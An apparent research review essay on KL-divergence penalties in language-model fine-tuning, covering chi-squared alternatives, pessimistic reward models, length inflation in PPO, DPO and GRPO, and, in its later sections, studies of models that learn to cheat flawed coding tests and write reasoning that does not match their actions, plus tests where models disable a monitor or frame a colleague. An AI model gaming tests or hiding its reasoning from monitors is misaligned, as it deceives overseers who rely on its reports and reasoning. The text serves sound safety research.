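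They propose a pessimistic reference model. It keeps every hypothesis about people that has enough weight given the data, and it gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns. If one hypothesis gives an action 30% and another gives it zero, the reference model gives it zero. These minimums can add up to less than one, and the model uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. As long as the true description of people is among the hypotheses it keeps, the reference model never gives an action more probability than people do. A KL budget measured from this model is then at least as strict as one measured from people. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models. Staying close to human behaviour could also limit a system that might otherwise outperform people.

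### Penalising rare answers more heavily

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so it rises slowly as an answer gets rarer under the reference model. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

Raising an answer's probability from 20% to 60% gives a KL divergence of 0.38 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 1. Raising it from 0.0001% to 50% gives a KL divergence of 6.2 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 250,000.

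*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) connects the chi-squared divergence to errors in the reward. A reward model trained on the reference model's answers has a small typical error ε on those answers. On another model's answers, its average error is at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $\chi^2$ is that model's divergence from the reference model. A chi-squared penalty can therefore offset the amount by which the reward model may overestimate, while a KL penalty may be too small to do so. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β can multiply an answer's probability by up to $e^{R/\beta}$. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength lowers this limit to about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and β = 0.1, the limits are about 22,000 and 11.

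χPO changes DPO slightly by replacing the log ratio in the loss with the sum of the ratio and its logarithm. With $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen β, the trained model falls short of any chosen competitor by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is one plus the competitor's chi-squared divergence from the reference model. If a good model keeps to answers the reference model often gives, χPO will come close to matching it, even if the data don't cover other answers. The comparable guarantee for DPO depends on how well the data cover every model that training could produce. The proof for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the language model can represent the optimum. χPO also isn't guaranteed to find excellent answers that the reference model hardly ever writes.

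Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a safe answer worth 0.5 points, which the reference model gives half the time, and two rare answers. One rare answer is worth a point, and the other is worth nothing, as are all the remaining answers. Suppose each rare answer has a probability of one in 2,000 and the data contain 1,000 comparisons. The chance that neither rare answer appears in the data is about 14%, and in that case the reward model may swap their rewards. If it does, the KL optimum at β = 0.072 gives the worthless rare answer about half the time. Adding the chi-squared penalty at the same β reduces this to 0.4%. Doubling β with the KL penalty alone reduces it to about 3%, so a well-chosen KL penalty works in this case, but the paper also constructs a more elaborate case in which no β works well.

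χPO was tested on summarizing Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table shows win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO held up much better with a weak penalty or long training, but at the best settings the two methods were about equal. χPO also stayed much closer to the reference model at the same β. Its advantage may therefore come from a stronger penalty overall, and the table can't show whether it learns better features at a given distance.

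Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a related bound. If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of ρ across the reference model's behaviour, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the fine-tuned model has a chi-squared divergence of 1 from the reference model, a proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees some true improvement. At the same correlation, the proxy gain would have to exceed 300 standard deviations if the fine-tuned model gave an answer half the time that the reference model gives one time in a million.

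Their experiments show a much smaller difference between the two divergences. They tuned the penalty strength for each, then scored language models using a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality. The chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the starting model and 9.16 with no penalty. The gap between the penalties is smaller than the variation among the KL runs. In four simulated control problems, penalising each action with chi-squared did slightly better than KL in one and slightly worse in the other three.

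Penalising drift in the situations a system reaches made a bigger difference than penalising drift in its individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a controller that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy action by action but pushes blood sugar far outside the healthy range. For a language model that writes a single answer, the two ways of measuring drift are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or converse over many turns.

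Chi-squared has a clearer advantage with heavy-tailed rewards. In the earlier construction, raising the answers' probability from one in a billion to 1% gives a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 100,000. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence, a family that includes the logarithm of one plus chi-squared, allows only a finite gain for a broad class of heavy tails. They note that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they created heavy tails artificially for some experiments.

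### Making the reward model pessimistic

Another approach is to correct the reward and leave out the penalty. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) started with an ordinary reward model for Reddit summaries and trained it further. At each step, they drew 64 summaries per post from a supervised model and kept the one with the highest score. They then trained the reward model to score these summaries lower relative to typical ones while still predicting the labellers' choices, so a summary could keep a high score only if the labelled data supported it.

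One-billion-parameter Pythia models were trained with PPO on both rewards, with and without a KL penalty. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was used to compare their summaries with human-written ones.

| | Win rate | KL distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, KL penalty | 40.2% | 9.2 nats |
| Ordinary reward, no penalty | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic reward, KL penalty | 36.0% | 11.6 nats |
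| Pessimistic reward, no penalty | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

Removing the penalty ruined the summaries under the ordinary reward but improved them under the pessimistic one. This is good evidence that the collapse came from errors in the reward, since the optimiser was the same and the successful model also moved a long way from its reference. But correcting the reward barely improved on an ordinary KL penalty in summarisation. The other methods tested were also close, with 39.2% for χPO and 38.8% for DPO. The pessimistic reward had a clearer advantage when the task was to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, with a score of 98.3 against 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty.

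The pessimistic training also still used the reference model's summaries as its baseline, so some of the preference for familiar answers moved from the penalty into the reward. Selecting the best of 64 answers takes a model at most 4.2 nats from its starting point, and the paper's guarantee covers only models that select answers in this way. That guarantee therefore doesn't explain why the reward remained reliable at 114 nats. The result also might not hold for larger models or harder tasks.

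The 114 nats are also evidence against the other half of the premise, that good answers incur only a small KL penalty. Much of that distance could come from harmless changes in wording, which add up over a summary's tokens, but a KL penalty with β = 0.05 would still have subtracted 5.7 points of reward for the full 114 nats.

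## Does a stronger penalty make models rely less on length?

If a KL penalty steers models toward genuine features, a stronger penalty should raise the share of the reward gain that comes from something other than longer answers. Singhal and colleagues measured this share at their usual penalty strength of 0.04 and at 0.12, in models tuned with ordinary reward models. The share rose on WebGPT, hardly changed on Stack and fell on RLCD.

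### Comparing answers of similar length

To separate the effect of length on reward from other effects, the researchers sorted answers from the supervised and tuned models into bins 20 tokens wide. Within each bin, they subtracted the supervised model's average reward from the tuned model's. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the non-length reward gain. The rest of the gain comes from the tuned model writing more answers of the lengths that already scored well.

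Suppose a supervised model writes 80 short answers that score 0 and 20 long ones that score 1, for an average of 0.2. After tuning, it writes 20 short answers that score 0.1 and 80 long ones that score 1.1, for an average of 0.9. The average rose by 0.7, but answers of a given length improved by only 0.1, so the non-length share of the gain is 14%.

The last two rows of the table give win rates against the model tuned at 0.04, as judged by the simulated annotators.

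| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-length share, β = 0.04 | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share, β = 0.12 | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Length, supervised model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Length, β = 0.04 | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Length, β = 0.12 | 120 tokens | 250 tokens | 97 tokens |
| Win rate, β = 0.12 | 45% | 45% | 43% |
| Win rate, supervised model | 42% | 42% | 37% |

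The large rise on WebGPT is misleading because the non-length gain barely moved, from 0.02 to 0.03 points, while the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20. The stronger penalty mainly removed gain that came from length. The judges also preferred the more weakly penalised model's answers to those of the strongly penalised model, which did only slightly better against the weakly penalised model than the supervised model had.

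The 2.0% figure is also unreliable. At the usual penalty, the tuned model's WebGPT answers were so much longer than the supervised model's that few bins held answers from both, so Singhal and colleagues added the stronger penalty to this analysis. The total gains are uncertain too. Average rewards reported elsewhere in the paper imply gains of 0.70 and 0.39 points at the two strengths. If the total were 0.39, a non-length gain of 0.03 would be 8% of it.

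On RLCD, length accounted for a larger share of the gain under the stronger penalty, the opposite of what the view predicts. The total gain fell from 0.94 to 0.61 points. The part due to length fell by less than a third, while the rest fell by more than half, from 0.25 to about 0.12. Answers were no shorter on average.

According to the covariance formula, a stronger penalty shrinks all small changes by the same factor, so the share should stay roughly constant. The share rose in one case, fell in another and changed little in the third, which fits that prediction better than a general shift toward genuine features, although each figure comes from a single run. The researchers could not test much stronger penalties because training did not converge with penalties above 0.12.

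Even a clear rise in the share would not have shown that more of the gain was real improvement. The reward in each bin is still the proxy reward, so a non-length gain could come from another superficial feature, such as a confident tone. Some of the gain from length could also be real improvement.

### The reward model as the main source

Singhal and colleagues also tried discarding answers above a length limit, rescaling the rewards, and subtracting a penalty for length. Where training worked, answers were usually shorter than with standard PPO and always earned less reward, but they were always longer than the supervised model's. Length accounted for about the same share of the gain throughout. Several runs failed, including those with the length penalty on WebGPT and Stack, where reward did not rise.

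The researchers concluded that the bias towards length came mainly from the reward models. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would match the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. The reward models favoured longer answers much more. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 on the three datasets.

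The team tracked each comparison through several passes of reward-model training to see how a small imbalance became a strong preference. For most pairs, the reward model never learned to score one answer much higher than the other. Where it did, the longer answer had mostly won the comparison. When it scored the wrong answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one. The model therefore seems to have learned to use length from a small set of easy examples, while learning little from the rest.

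Changing the preference data had stronger effects than changing the penalty, but they were not reliable. The team removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On Stack, this cut the reward model's correlation with length from 0.55 to −0.09. The language model tuned with it wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the supervised model's 203, and beat the standard tuned model in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted preferences barely better than chance. On RLCD, its correlation with length stayed at 0.62 despite the balancing.

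Scores from a reward model for harmlessness correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3, and training against that model did not make answers longer. So reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does not lengthen answers by itself.

### Separating length from quality in the reward

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared many more penalty strengths. They tuned Vicuna-7B on conversations with PPO, using values of β from 0.0025 to 0.02 and varying the learning rate and other settings. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts. Each model's win score was 50 plus its percentage of wins minus its percentage of losses. Because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, the researchers looked for the best win score at each average answer length.

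Larger penalties prevented excessive length, but they also kept the model closer to its starting point and lowered the win score. When the researchers capped the reward for each answer, β made little difference at lengths near the starting model's. They found no simple rule for choosing the settings and turned to the reward model instead.

Their reward model has two outputs, computed from the same internal representation of an answer. One output, $r_Q$, is meant to capture quality and the other, $r_L$, length. Their sum has to predict the labellers' choices. An extra term in the loss pushes the two apart:

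$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L),$$

where $L$ is the answer's length and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. Minimising this term makes $r_L$ follow length closely and removes the correlation between $r_Q$ and length. A further term keeps the weights that produce the two outputs at right angles to each other. The language model then trains on $r_Q$ alone, still with a KL penalty, and the researchers discard $r_L$.

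The quality output had a −0.03 correlation with length and predicted 69.2% of the labellers' choices, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. Models trained on it had better win scores than models trained on the ordinary reward at any average length above 210 tokens, although the researchers had used more computing power to tune the ordinary runs. Eight students compared models matched for average length and also preferred the answers from those trained on the quality output, by a larger margin when the models wrote longer answers.

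The new reward model still tends to favour longer answers, even though the correlation is near zero. When labellers preferred the shorter of two answers, the model chose it only 45% of the time, up from 39%. Labellers preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Together with the model's accuracy on those pairs, this implies that it chose the longer answer about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. The correlation covers answers to many different prompts, so it can be zero even if the model tends to favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt. Some of that tendency may be justified.

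### Length in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to fix, but it also makes answers longer. In the two datasets that Park and colleagues used, preferred answers were only 5% and 8% longer than rejected ones on average. Models trained with DPO on these datasets wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

The term they added to the loss to discourage length comes from subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the reward, where $|y|$ is again the length in tokens, and repeating the derivation of DPO. The new loss is

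$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big),$$

where $h$ is the log ratio of an answer, as before. The added term attributes part of each preference to length, so the model has less to learn from a pair in which the longer answer won. At β = 0.1, a 73% preference normally requires the log ratios to differ by 10 nats. With α at 0.01, a gap of 5 nats is enough if the preferred answer was 50 tokens longer than its rival, but the gap must reach 15 if it was 50 tokens shorter.

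This correction allows a direct comparison between limiting length and limiting drift. Park and colleagues trained some models with ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and others with a weaker KL penalty plus the length term. Among models whose answers had about the same average length, those trained with the length term had moved further from the reference model and had significantly higher win rates, with improvements close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. The strong KL penalty kept answers short, but it also limited changes that GPT-4, the judge, scored as improvements. Because the answers were matched for length, this is better evidence than win rates alone, although it covers only one model with 2.8 billion parameters.

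### Does adding up the tokens favour long answers?

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trace part of the problem to DPO's loss. An answer's log ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms. They argue that DPO therefore overestimates how much better the preferred answer is if it is the longer of the two, and underestimates this if it is the shorter.

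Suppose training has raised the log probability of each token in a preferred answer by 0.03 nats on average, and of each token in a rejected answer by 0.01 nats. If both answers have 100 tokens, the gap between their log ratios is 3 − 1 = 2 nats. If only the preferred answer has 200 tokens, the gap is 6 − 1 = 5 nats. If only the rejected answer has 200 tokens, the gap is 3 − 2 = 1 nat. The average increases per token are the same in all three cases.

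SamPO randomly picks as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains, and sums over only those. In the example, the gap would then be about 2 nats every time. The drawback is that DPO's link to the optimum of the penalised objective depends on summing over all tokens.

The explanation is incomplete, because the error can change direction if training makes both answers less likely. Suppose the log-probability changes by −0.01 nats per token for the preferred answer and −0.03 for the rejected one. The gap is 1 nat if the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, but 5 nats if the lengths are swapped. DPO also puts less weight on pairs whose gap is already large, so overestimating the gap does not by itself make a pair more influential. However, each update acts on more tokens in a long answer, which is part of Lu and colleagues' argument.

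Their experiments show that DPO's results depend heavily on whether the preferred answer is the longer one. They took two sets of 27,000 comparisons from the same source. The preferred answer was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. They trained Tulu2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that averaged 49.7 across five benchmarks before this training, on each set separately. DPO raised the average to 51.0 with the first set but lowered it to 40.6 with the second. With SamPO, the second set gave 49.7, so SamPO prevented the drop but did not improve the model on those data.

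Lu and colleagues also trained the model on the full dataset and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts win rates for length.

| | Average length | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 262 tokens | 10.0% |
| DPO | 372 tokens | 15.0% |
| DPO with the length term | 250 tokens | 13.4% |
| SamPO | 339 tokens | 17.6% |

SamPO gave the best adjusted win rate but removed only 30% of the extra length, so summing over tokens is probably not the main cause of that length. Results vary across models and data. DPO barely changed the length of Llama3-8B-Instruct's responses, which went from 421 tokens to 422, and on Reddit summaries a smaller model wrote more with SamPO (70 tokens) than with DPO (54). SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages over tokens, made conversational replies too short, at 15 tokens on average. One reply was just "Sure!", where the preferred answer offered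 to provide some links.

### Chat models in 2026

Recent models still write longer responses when developers train them against a learned reward. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models for chat with GRPO and with their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³). The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for length, but the scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, are not.

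| | Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,171 tokens, 77.2 | 778 tokens, 50.2 | 737 tokens, 40.1 |
| GRPO | 2,343 tokens, 90.6 | 1,670 tokens, 53.5 | 1,993 tokens, 33.9 |
| GR³ | 1,178 tokens, 92.8 | 765 tokens, 55.8 | 859 tokens, 44.1 |

Under GRPO, the smaller model's unadjusted Arena-Hard score rose from 66.6 to 85.8, but its length-adjusted score fell. For the larger model, GR³ removed nearly all the growth in length and still improved both scores, so the extra length was not needed for the improvement.

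These chat runs used a very weak KL penalty, with β at 0.001. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation among answers to the same prompt, so 100 nats of drift would incur a penalty of a tenth of a standard deviation. The doubling in length shows that such a weak penalty does not prevent verbosity, but it is little evidence about the effect of a strong one. The paper's runs on mathematics and code had no KL penalty.

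GR³ multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length:

$$\hat r = r\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,|y|/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt. If a training method instead subtracts a length penalty, a useless answer can earn more just by being short. Li and colleagues found that subtracting a penalty quickly shortened the answers and lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. Under multiplication, an answer with no reward gains nothing from brevity.

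The correction in the chat runs was tiny. With α at 0.00133, an answer twice the average length received a reward about 0.13% lower than an equally good answer of average length. This can still matter in GRPO, because its rescaling magnifies small differences when the answers to a prompt receive nearly equal rewards.

Some growth in length is not caused by a reward model's bias toward long answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its reasoning models, describes answers that quickly grew longer during training on human preferences. Most of the growth was in the chain of thought, which was not shown to the reward model, so a reward model with no length bias would not have prevented it. The developers adjusted the reward to favour shorter responses among those to the same prompt, which reduced verbosity by 30% without lowering accuracy.

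The training data and the loss function also affect answer length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that a model that reads text and images wrote much shorter answers after training on one dataset, and longer ones when the researchers kept the same algorithm but added a second dataset of mathematics problems. The paper distinguishes such effects of the reward from preferences for length built into the loss, such as the one in GRPO's loss.

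### Remedies for the reward and remedies for drift

A larger β limits how far the model drifts, as do stopping early and taking more cautious PPO steps. These remedies restrain every feature that training changes, useful or not. Balanced preference data, the two-output reward model and GR³ change how much the model gains from length. Park and colleagues' correction does too, because it comes from subtracting a length penalty from the reward, although it appears in the DPO loss. SamPO changes how the loss counts tokens.

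At the optimum, rescaling the reward only changes the strength of the penalty, so halving all rewards has the same effect as doubling β. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs, rescaling gave answers of 128 tokens, close to the 120 tokens from tripling β.

Changing the reward has risks that a uniform limit on drift avoids. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.02 and a length penalty that subtracted four or eight points of reward for every 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the length penalty caused the shift.

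The covariance formula suggests how this can happen. If training subtracts $\lambda L$ from the reward $r$, where $L$ is length, then with a strong KL penalty the average of any other feature $f$ changes by about

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f,r) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f,L)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model's shorter answers tend to sound more confident, the covariance between confidence and length is negative, so penalising length also makes the model sound more confident. Increasing β reduces this side effect and the intended effect on length by the same factor.

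A correction can also reverse the original bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on correct mathematics answers of different lengths. An older model gave the longer answers higher scores, while some of the best recent models gave them lower scores.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that an evaluator cannot tell from scores on a fixed set of answers whether a correction works, moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows every answer's true quality. The tuned model writes different answers, and the reward may behave differently on them. They recommend training models against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence, agreement with the user and correctness in the models' own answers. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias.

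## Does the penalty stop cheating in coding and reasoning tasks?

Cheating on coding problems is easier to identify than superficial learning in a model that writes longer answers, since those answers may also be better. Researchers can run a program on sound tests to check whether the model earned its reward without solving the problem. In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, trained open models on coding problems with flawed tests. The models learned to cheat at most of the penalty strengths tried, and the penalty made them less likely to mention the cheating in their chain of thought.

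### Cheating at different penalty strengths

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) began as an attempt to replicate, with open models, an Anthropic study of misalignment arising from reward hacking. The researchers trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. They used competitive programming problems, excluding those Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try. Each environment had the same three flaws, any of which let a program pass without solving the problem.

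Passing the tests earned four points and laying out the reasoning correctly earned one. The reward did not favour cheating over an honest solution, but the models could hardly ever find an honest one. In the main experiment, the system prompt described the flaws and told the model not to use them. The team trained each model with β at 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to cheat at most of these settings. In one run, the larger Olmo model learned to cheat but later stopped. In separate runs of that model, which also included β at 0.1, cheating appeared sooner and more consistently with a weaker penalty. The smaller Olmo model, trained with β at 0.02, learned to cheat under all six versions of the prompt, including one that described cheating as misaligned.

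This is unsurprising given the size of the penalty. The training algorithm, DAPO, measures rewards in standard deviations, as GRPO does. At β = 0.02, a reward advantage of one standard deviation offsets the penalty on 50 nats of drift, and a model needs only 13.8 nats to use a one-in-a-million exploit every time. At β = 0.1, the same advantage offsets only 10 nats, but a cheat that the prompt describes is presumably much more likely than one in a million and so needs less drift. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical study of training with faulty automatic tests, makes the same point more generally. A KL penalty limits how much a model changes but not the direction of the change, and it guarantees that cheating stays rare only if cheating was rare in the reference model and the limit on drift is small.

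How easily a model can find the cheat matters even without a penalty. Golechha and colleagues also ran a version in which they left the flaws out of the prompt and instead first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them. With β at zero, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the team later also described the flaws in the prompt to models trained on the documents, all four learned to cheat.

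The difficulty of the problems also encouraged cheating. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models in a different flawed coding environment. In all five runs of each model, the model first tried to cheat and failed, then solved problems honestly for a while, then went back to cheating and succeeded. With easier problems, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, kept solving them honestly. Limiting how many correct solutions could count towards each update made cheating return sooner. Wu and Tang did not compare penalty strengths, but their results suggest that the AISI problems, which the models could almost never solve, were close to a worst case.

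The AISI cheats also worked on every problem, which probably made them easier to learn. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) used an automatic checker that accepted certain wrong answers, and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the overall rate of false passes fixed. Models cheated more when more problems shared a wrong answer, in all three training set-ups and at every learning rate where training converged. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, so it came from updates on one problem carrying over to others. A penalty strong enough to suppress a cheat that works on one problem in a thousand might therefore not suppress one that works on all of them.

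### Reasoning that does not match the behaviour

While reading the models' answers, Golechha and colleagues noticed that some models worked towards an honest solution in their chain of thought but then submitted a program that cheated. They call this unfaithful reasoning, and use the same term when a model reasons towards cheating but then submits an honest solution. The prompt had told the models to keep their reasoning and actions consistent. In one pair of runs for each Olmo model, unfaithful reasoning was much more common at β = 0.02 than with no penalty, although both settings produced cheating.

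Two pairs of runs could differ by chance, so in June 2026 the UK AISI team published a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. It repeated the comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model with three random seeds, changing only the penalty. The reasoning in the penalised runs was consistently less faithful. In a one-seed test on Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without a penalty and nearly 100% with one.

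This matters because developers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. They use a KL penalty partly to keep that reasoning legible. It probably did so in these runs, but the reasoning described something other than what the model was doing. This fits the view that a penalty keeps a model's wording natural without restraining what the model uses the words to do. The penalised models also cheated, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the penalty steers a model toward genuine quality.

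In one set of runs in the March study, which combined document training with the descriptive prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model cheated without mentioning it. The document-trained models normally had β at zero. If these runs did too, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it even though there was no KL penalty.

### Why a penalty might separate reasoning from action

The AISI team's preferred explanation is that the penalty acts as a small hidden reward on the reasoning. On average, training with a KL penalty is equivalent to giving each token an extra reward of

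$$-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the reference model would start writing a plan to cheat 0.1% of the time and the trained model does so half the time. At β = 0.02, the penalty for starting the plan is 0.02·ln 500, or about 0.12 points, which is tiny beside the four points for passing the tests. But if the model can cheat just as well without writing the plan, the plan adds no reward, and even a small penalty will gradually remove it. The KL term made up only about 2–3% of the total loss in these runs. The team also found that the divergence on reasoning tokens was much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one where it had rewarded faithfulness.

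On this account, a cheat that the model could find only by reasoning about it would stay visible, because the model would lose the reward if it dropped the reasoning. The team therefore tested whether stronger models need to reason to find cheats. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always identify the flaws in several existing test environments without writing any reasoning first. The test measured only whether the models could find the flaws. Safety training would normally keep the models from exploiting them.

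The follow-up considers three rival explanations:

- **Habits of the starting model.** A model trained on examples of honest problem-solving may continue to write in that style whatever it does. This may explain Qwen's high rate without a penalty, but the unpenalised Olmo runs were faithful.
- **Memorisation.** With three cheats that work everywhere, a model can learn to produce one by rote. The unpenalised Olmo models had the same three cheats available and still described them, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. It could still be part of how the penalty works, as the March study suggested.
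- **Hidden reasoning.** The model may work out the cheat internally, so that its written reasoning plays no part. The team expected a model that did this to misbehave more widely than one that had memorised the cheats, and the unfaithful models did not show much wider misbehaviour.

The formula for the optimum raises a further difficulty for the preferred explanation. Write $z$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the program. If the reward depends only on the program, the factor $e^{r(a)/\beta}$ is the same for all reasoning that leads to it, so

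$$\pi^*(z\mid a) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid a).$$

When the optimal model cheats, it reasons the way the reference model does when the reference model writes the same program. Suppose the reference model plans to cheat in one answer in 1,000 and follows through 90% of the time, while after honest reasoning it cheats once in 100,000 answers. It then writes a plan before 99% of its cheating, and so does the optimal model at every β above zero. If the reference model instead cheats once in 100 answers after honest reasoning, it writes a plan before only 8% of its cheating. A penalty therefore makes the optimal model unfaithful only if the reference model's rare cheating is mostly unfaithful, and the AISI team does not report whether it was.

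The way the penalty enters training could explain a different result. The AISI runs put it in the loss, as GRPO does, where each token is compared with the reference model given the text so far. A written plan to cheat makes the cheating program more likely under the reference model, which lowers the penalty on the program. But the update to each reasoning token includes only the penalty on that token's own drift, so it leaves out this effect. Subtracting the penalty from the reward would include it. Repeating the experiment that way would show whether the mismatch comes from limiting drift or from putting the penalty in the loss.

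### Penalising only the answer

If the penalty on reasoning tokens causes the mismatch, removing it should reduce the mismatch. The AISI team trained a model with the penalty applied only to the program. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning.

The improvement supports the team's explanation, but the explanation is incomplete because half of the mismatch remained. Olmo's reasoning had been largely faithful with no penalty, so a penalty on the program alone must also have contributed to the mismatch. Pulling the program back toward the reference model may affect the reasoning too, because the model uses the same parameters to write both.

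*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) uses a similar constraint when training models to write reasoning that is easier to monitor. The constraint keeps a model's output close to what the reference model would produce after the same reasoning, but lets the reasoning change. According to the paper, such training can succeed in two ways. A model may keep its behaviour and start describing it, or it may switch to different reasoning and different behaviour. The constraint doesn't favour either outcome, and which one happens depends on what the reference model already does and what training reaches most easily.

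The AISI team also tried rewarding faithfulness directly. A language model compared each program with the reasoning, and a mismatch reduced the reward by half a point. Nearly all the reasoning became faithful, even with the KL penalty, but the model being trained kept cheating. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) also found that models could become more open about cheating without cheating less, in a task where they repair faulty code. Its changes to the training method made models mention their shortcuts more often but did not make the shortcuts rarer. With every method, the pass rate approached 100% on visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden tests.

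The AISI team warns that a model rewarded by a judge of its reasoning could learn to earn high scores in unintended ways, but the team did not test for this.

### Misalignment outside the coding tasks

In the follow-up, models that described their cheating gave misaligned answers in other tests about three times as often as those that did not describe it. The tests included questions about AI alignment and situations in which the model could disable a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

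The higher rate appeared both in the model trained without a penalty and in the model trained with a penalty plus the reward for faithfulness. It can therefore occur even with a KL penalty, and it seems to be linked to the reasoning. The team suggests that a model that repeatedly writes out a decision to cheat may absorb the decision more deeply, while a model that cheats by rote learns something narrower. Developers might then face a trade-off, because the models that are easier to monitor would also learn more misalignment from the same flawed tasks.

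The evidence for this is thin. In the March study, scores varied widely between models and tests, and most of the increase came from the two situations involving the monitor and the colleague. For the smaller Olmo model, the combined misalignment score was 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% at β = 0.02, even though the penalised model reasoned less faithfully. For the larger model, the highest score at any penalty strength tested was 8.6%, at β = 0, and the highest at β = 0.1 was 4.4%. Golechha and colleagues also note that misalignment may be harder to detect in a model that doesn't state its aims, so some of the threefold difference could come from how visible the misalignment is.

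The paper lists other limits. The training was shorter and simpler than a developer's full process, and the largest model had 120 billion parameters. Real training environments may contain cheats that are harder to find or that work on only a few problems. The results for GPT-OSS are harder to interpret because OpenAI had already put those models through its own later stages of training.

### Penalising steep gradients

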